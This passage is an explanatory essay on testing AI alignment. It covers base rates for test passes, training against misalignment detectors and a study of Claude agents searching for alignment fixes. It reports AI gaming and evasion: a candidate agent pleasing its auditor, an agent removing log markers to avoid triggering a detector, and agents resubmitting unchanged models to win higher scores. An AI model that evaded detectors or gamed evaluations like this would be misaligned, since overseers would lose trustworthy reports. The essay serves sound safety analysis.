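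*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a method in which machines check that the program and tests match the specification and that the program passes the tests. A person must judge whether the specification fits the situation in which people will use the program.

### What each difference can remove

| Difference between the authors | Mistakes it can remove | Mistakes it can leave |
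|---|---|---|
| Context | Misreadings copied from the first author's code, notes or tests, and cases the first author forgot | Misreadings that the same model makes again from the same specification |
| Model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that many models find plausible |
| Method | Missing inputs and some weak checks | A false belief about the rule |
| Source of the specification | Errors and gaps in the original description | Errors in the new source |

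The shop's records of past orders could be a new source. If a customer with £60 of goods and a £15 discount paid for delivery, the records contradict the program. But if the faulty program produced those records, they will show free delivery and seem to confirm its rule. A second test writer can help even without knowing the answer, because if the two suites expect different delivery charges for the £60 order, the developers know what to ask the shop.

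## When the property being tested is alignment

The shop can say which delivery charge is right, but nobody can say as directly whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. Developers can't yet reliably read a neural network's goals from its weights, so they test its behaviour. But systems with different goals can behave alike in every test.

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy supplies at the lowest price. One candidate has this goal, while another has learned to place orders that its auditor will approve. The auditor approves only the cheapest offers, so both candidates pass. They may behave differently on orders that nobody checks, but a test can't reveal this because every order in it is checked.

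Guo and colleagues could compare Atari programs in hidden games because their goal was a high game score. A sealed audit of alignment can also hide its cases from the system, but developers have no agreed way to measure the system's goals. The cases that matter most may also be missing. A developer can't safely give an agent control of a bank's payments to see what it does, and a capable agent may recognise a simulation. If the tests include no such situations, reweighting the results can't correct for the omission.

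### When few candidates are aligned

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is aligned by the test's likelihood ratio, as it does for any other property. Suppose that 1% of the candidates a developer might train are aligned, and that aligned candidates pass a test twice as often as misaligned ones. A pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, so the candidate's chance of being aligned is only about 2%.

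A much better test, which 90% of aligned candidates and 10% of misaligned ones pass, would raise the chance that a passing candidate is aligned from 1% to about 8%. If 10% of candidates were aligned to begin with, the same test would raise it to 50%. Nobody knows the real base rate, so people who disagree about it can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same pass. Someone who believes that most training methods produce aligned systems needs a strong test less.

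Combining tests helps if their errors are independent. Three tests as good as the one above would raise the chance from 1% to 88%. But the errors of capable language models are often correlated, and a misaligned system that can fool one test may be able to fool the others.

The candidates may not be independent either, because many training methods may work if alignment is easy and perhaps none will if it is hard. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of candidates are aligned and that none are. The first candidate then has a 10% chance of being aligned, and passing the better test raises this to 50%. But if the first ten candidates fail, it becomes more likely that none are aligned, and a pass by the eleventh raises its chance to only about 19%. A developer who keeps testing candidates until one passes should therefore trust a late pass less than an early one.

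### Selecting with a detector and training against it

A developer can wait until training ends to use a misalignment detector, then discard any model that fails and train another. Or they can use it during training and penalise the model whenever the detector reports a problem.

Suppose again that 10% of candidate models are aligned, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the detector. If the detector is used only at the end, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training against the detector can remove this advantage. If a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training may find that change without altering the model's goals. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removing some markers from a log was enough to keep a detector from triggering. If every model learns to pass and none of their goals change, a model that passes has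 only a 10% chance of being aligned.

Training against a detector isn't always a mistake, because it can also change how many models are aligned. For example, it might double the share of aligned models from 10% to 20% but make every model pass.

| | Detector used only at the end | Detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Models that are aligned | 10% | 20% |
| Models that pass | 18% | 100% |
| Passing models that are aligned | 50% | 20% |
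| Average number of models trained until one passes | 5.6 | 1 |

A developer who can discard several models should save this detector until training is finished, but one who can do only a single training run, and will use the model whatever the result, does better to train with it. If training with the detector raised the share of aligned models above 50%, it would be the better choice in both cases.

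Such a large improvement is possible if a model's values form early and persist. A weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding good behaviour at that stage might shape its real goals. But a badly chosen measure can reduce the share of aligned models. For example, rewarding models for reporting few mistakes may favour those that hide them.

Training on a detector also removes a way of finding out whether the training worked. A sensible compromise is to train on some measures and reserve others for testing. Developers can also use a good detector on cheap trial models to learn which training methods to abandon, although repeatedly choosing methods this way will gradually make the detector less reliable.

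### Whether AI systems can judge alignment research

AI companies may hand AI systems much of the research into training methods that produce more aligned models. Someone must then judge the results, and alignment researchers disagree about how hard this is.

Some argue that evaluation isn't easier than production when Goodhart's law is the main obstacle. Mathematicians can check a proof in much less time than it took to find because they have exact definitions of the things it describes. Nobody has an equally exact definition of honesty or of an intended goal, so a reviewer must rely on a proxy, such as whether a model's answers look honest, and may approve a method that only makes the answers more convincing. Asking for more proposals and choosing the one that looks best makes this problem worse.

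Others reply that the difficulty varies by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced, even before anyone has stated it formally. They can recognise a good definition too, so alignment's current lack of definitions doesn't show that judging a new one would be as hard as inventing it. These researchers also object that cheating to raise a reward signal is a different problem from producing misleading research, so the ease of the first is weak evidence about the second.

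Both sides accept that work is harder to check in some fields than in others, and the second side places alignment somewhere in the middle. That seems reasonable, but the difficulty probably also varies within alignment. Checking a proof about a training algorithm is much like checking other mathematics. Checking an argument that a system will keep its goals as it becomes more capable is closer to checking one in philosophy, where experts often disagree about whether an argument succeeds.

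Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks of this second kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They set aside the possibility that an AI researcher sabotages the work or that nobody finds a solution. Even then, they argue, much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so its results may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was aligned, through an honest mistake like that of the programmer who misunderstood the delivery rule.

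### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, avoids the hardest of these judgements by choosing problems that benchmarks already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. In an earlier version, published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops "objective" from this passage and "reliably" from the title.

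Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The search ended after 48 hours, or earlier if scores stopped improving. For each of the ten behaviours, the table gives the main difference between the benchmarks on which the agents tried to improve scores and the held-out benchmark, which they never saw.

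| Failure | Behaviour | What was different in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | A new dataset with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick | An unseen type of trick |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Different games from the same benchmark |
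| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content | A scene with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | A regulation left out of the other tests |
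| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

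Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results from three to five benchmarks, which gives more weight to the weakest result than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gets 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

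According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on this measure, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark.

The final test used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the resulting conversation. Chen and colleagues tested whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark, and they didn't use the Petri results to choose anything. The retrained models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

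The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was coarse, because a score usually had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method. Instruction-following got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and say the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that nothing changed.

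### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which they needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to surpass.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck.

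The scoring rule made the lack of feedback especially damaging. An idea scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, and a researcher who saw that result might have been able to fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but this comparison makes the difference look larger than it was. The 85% averages the final results of several automated searches, while the 20% averages the ideas of six people, including the weaker ones. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at about 60% to 70%.

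Chen and colleagues take the results to support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made little difference to their results.

### Which mechanisms the design excludes

A bad candidate could still pass in any of the three ways, but the design prevents the versions that depend on the agents controlling their own tests. The agents couldn't choose easy cases, remove benchmarks or write their own misunderstandings into the expected answers.

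The tests may still be easier than real use. Most use small models in short exercises, whereas Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days. Other failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

The design guards better against narrow measures. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks from different sources, and when Chen and colleagues had them optimise only one, the improvement didn't generalise. Petri then added longer conversations and new scenarios. But a good score on all these tests doesn't establish which goals produced the model's behaviour. That may not matter much for the small models in this study, but it matters more for a system that can work out what its testers want to see.

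Shared mistakes could also come from the people who designed the tests. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to measure the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were improving. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, which they distinguish from lying when instructed to. This is a fair way to test whether a fix works in new situations, but if deployed models lie mainly for some other reason, neither set of benchmarks will measure that. Petri's scenarios also targeted the same mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged them, and it may have shared some blind spots with the Claude model that proposed the methods.

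A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One such attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the methods the study reported came from detected cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

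In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result on Petri was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri tests, which were not used to choose the methods. The 65% also covers only the ten failures in the study, while Anthropic's normal alignment training must address many others.

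### Claude's share of Anthropic's own research

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic built this measure from internal records, including Slack messages, using the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed.

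Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It calls the index a prototype and says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveats that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

As with alignment, no outside score can determine the right answer. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so most of what Claude didn't lead was just one level lower, at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. The 26% figure therefore depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. Some of the rise could also come from a change in the rating model or its instructions, unless the same rater scored the records for both February and August.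 Having people rate a sample would help show whether the rater was too generous.

METR has since assessed a related question as an outsider: how fast Anthropic is developing its AI systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that the pace was around twice that of a year earlier. METR interviewed staff and saw sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, partly to avoid helping others go faster, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.
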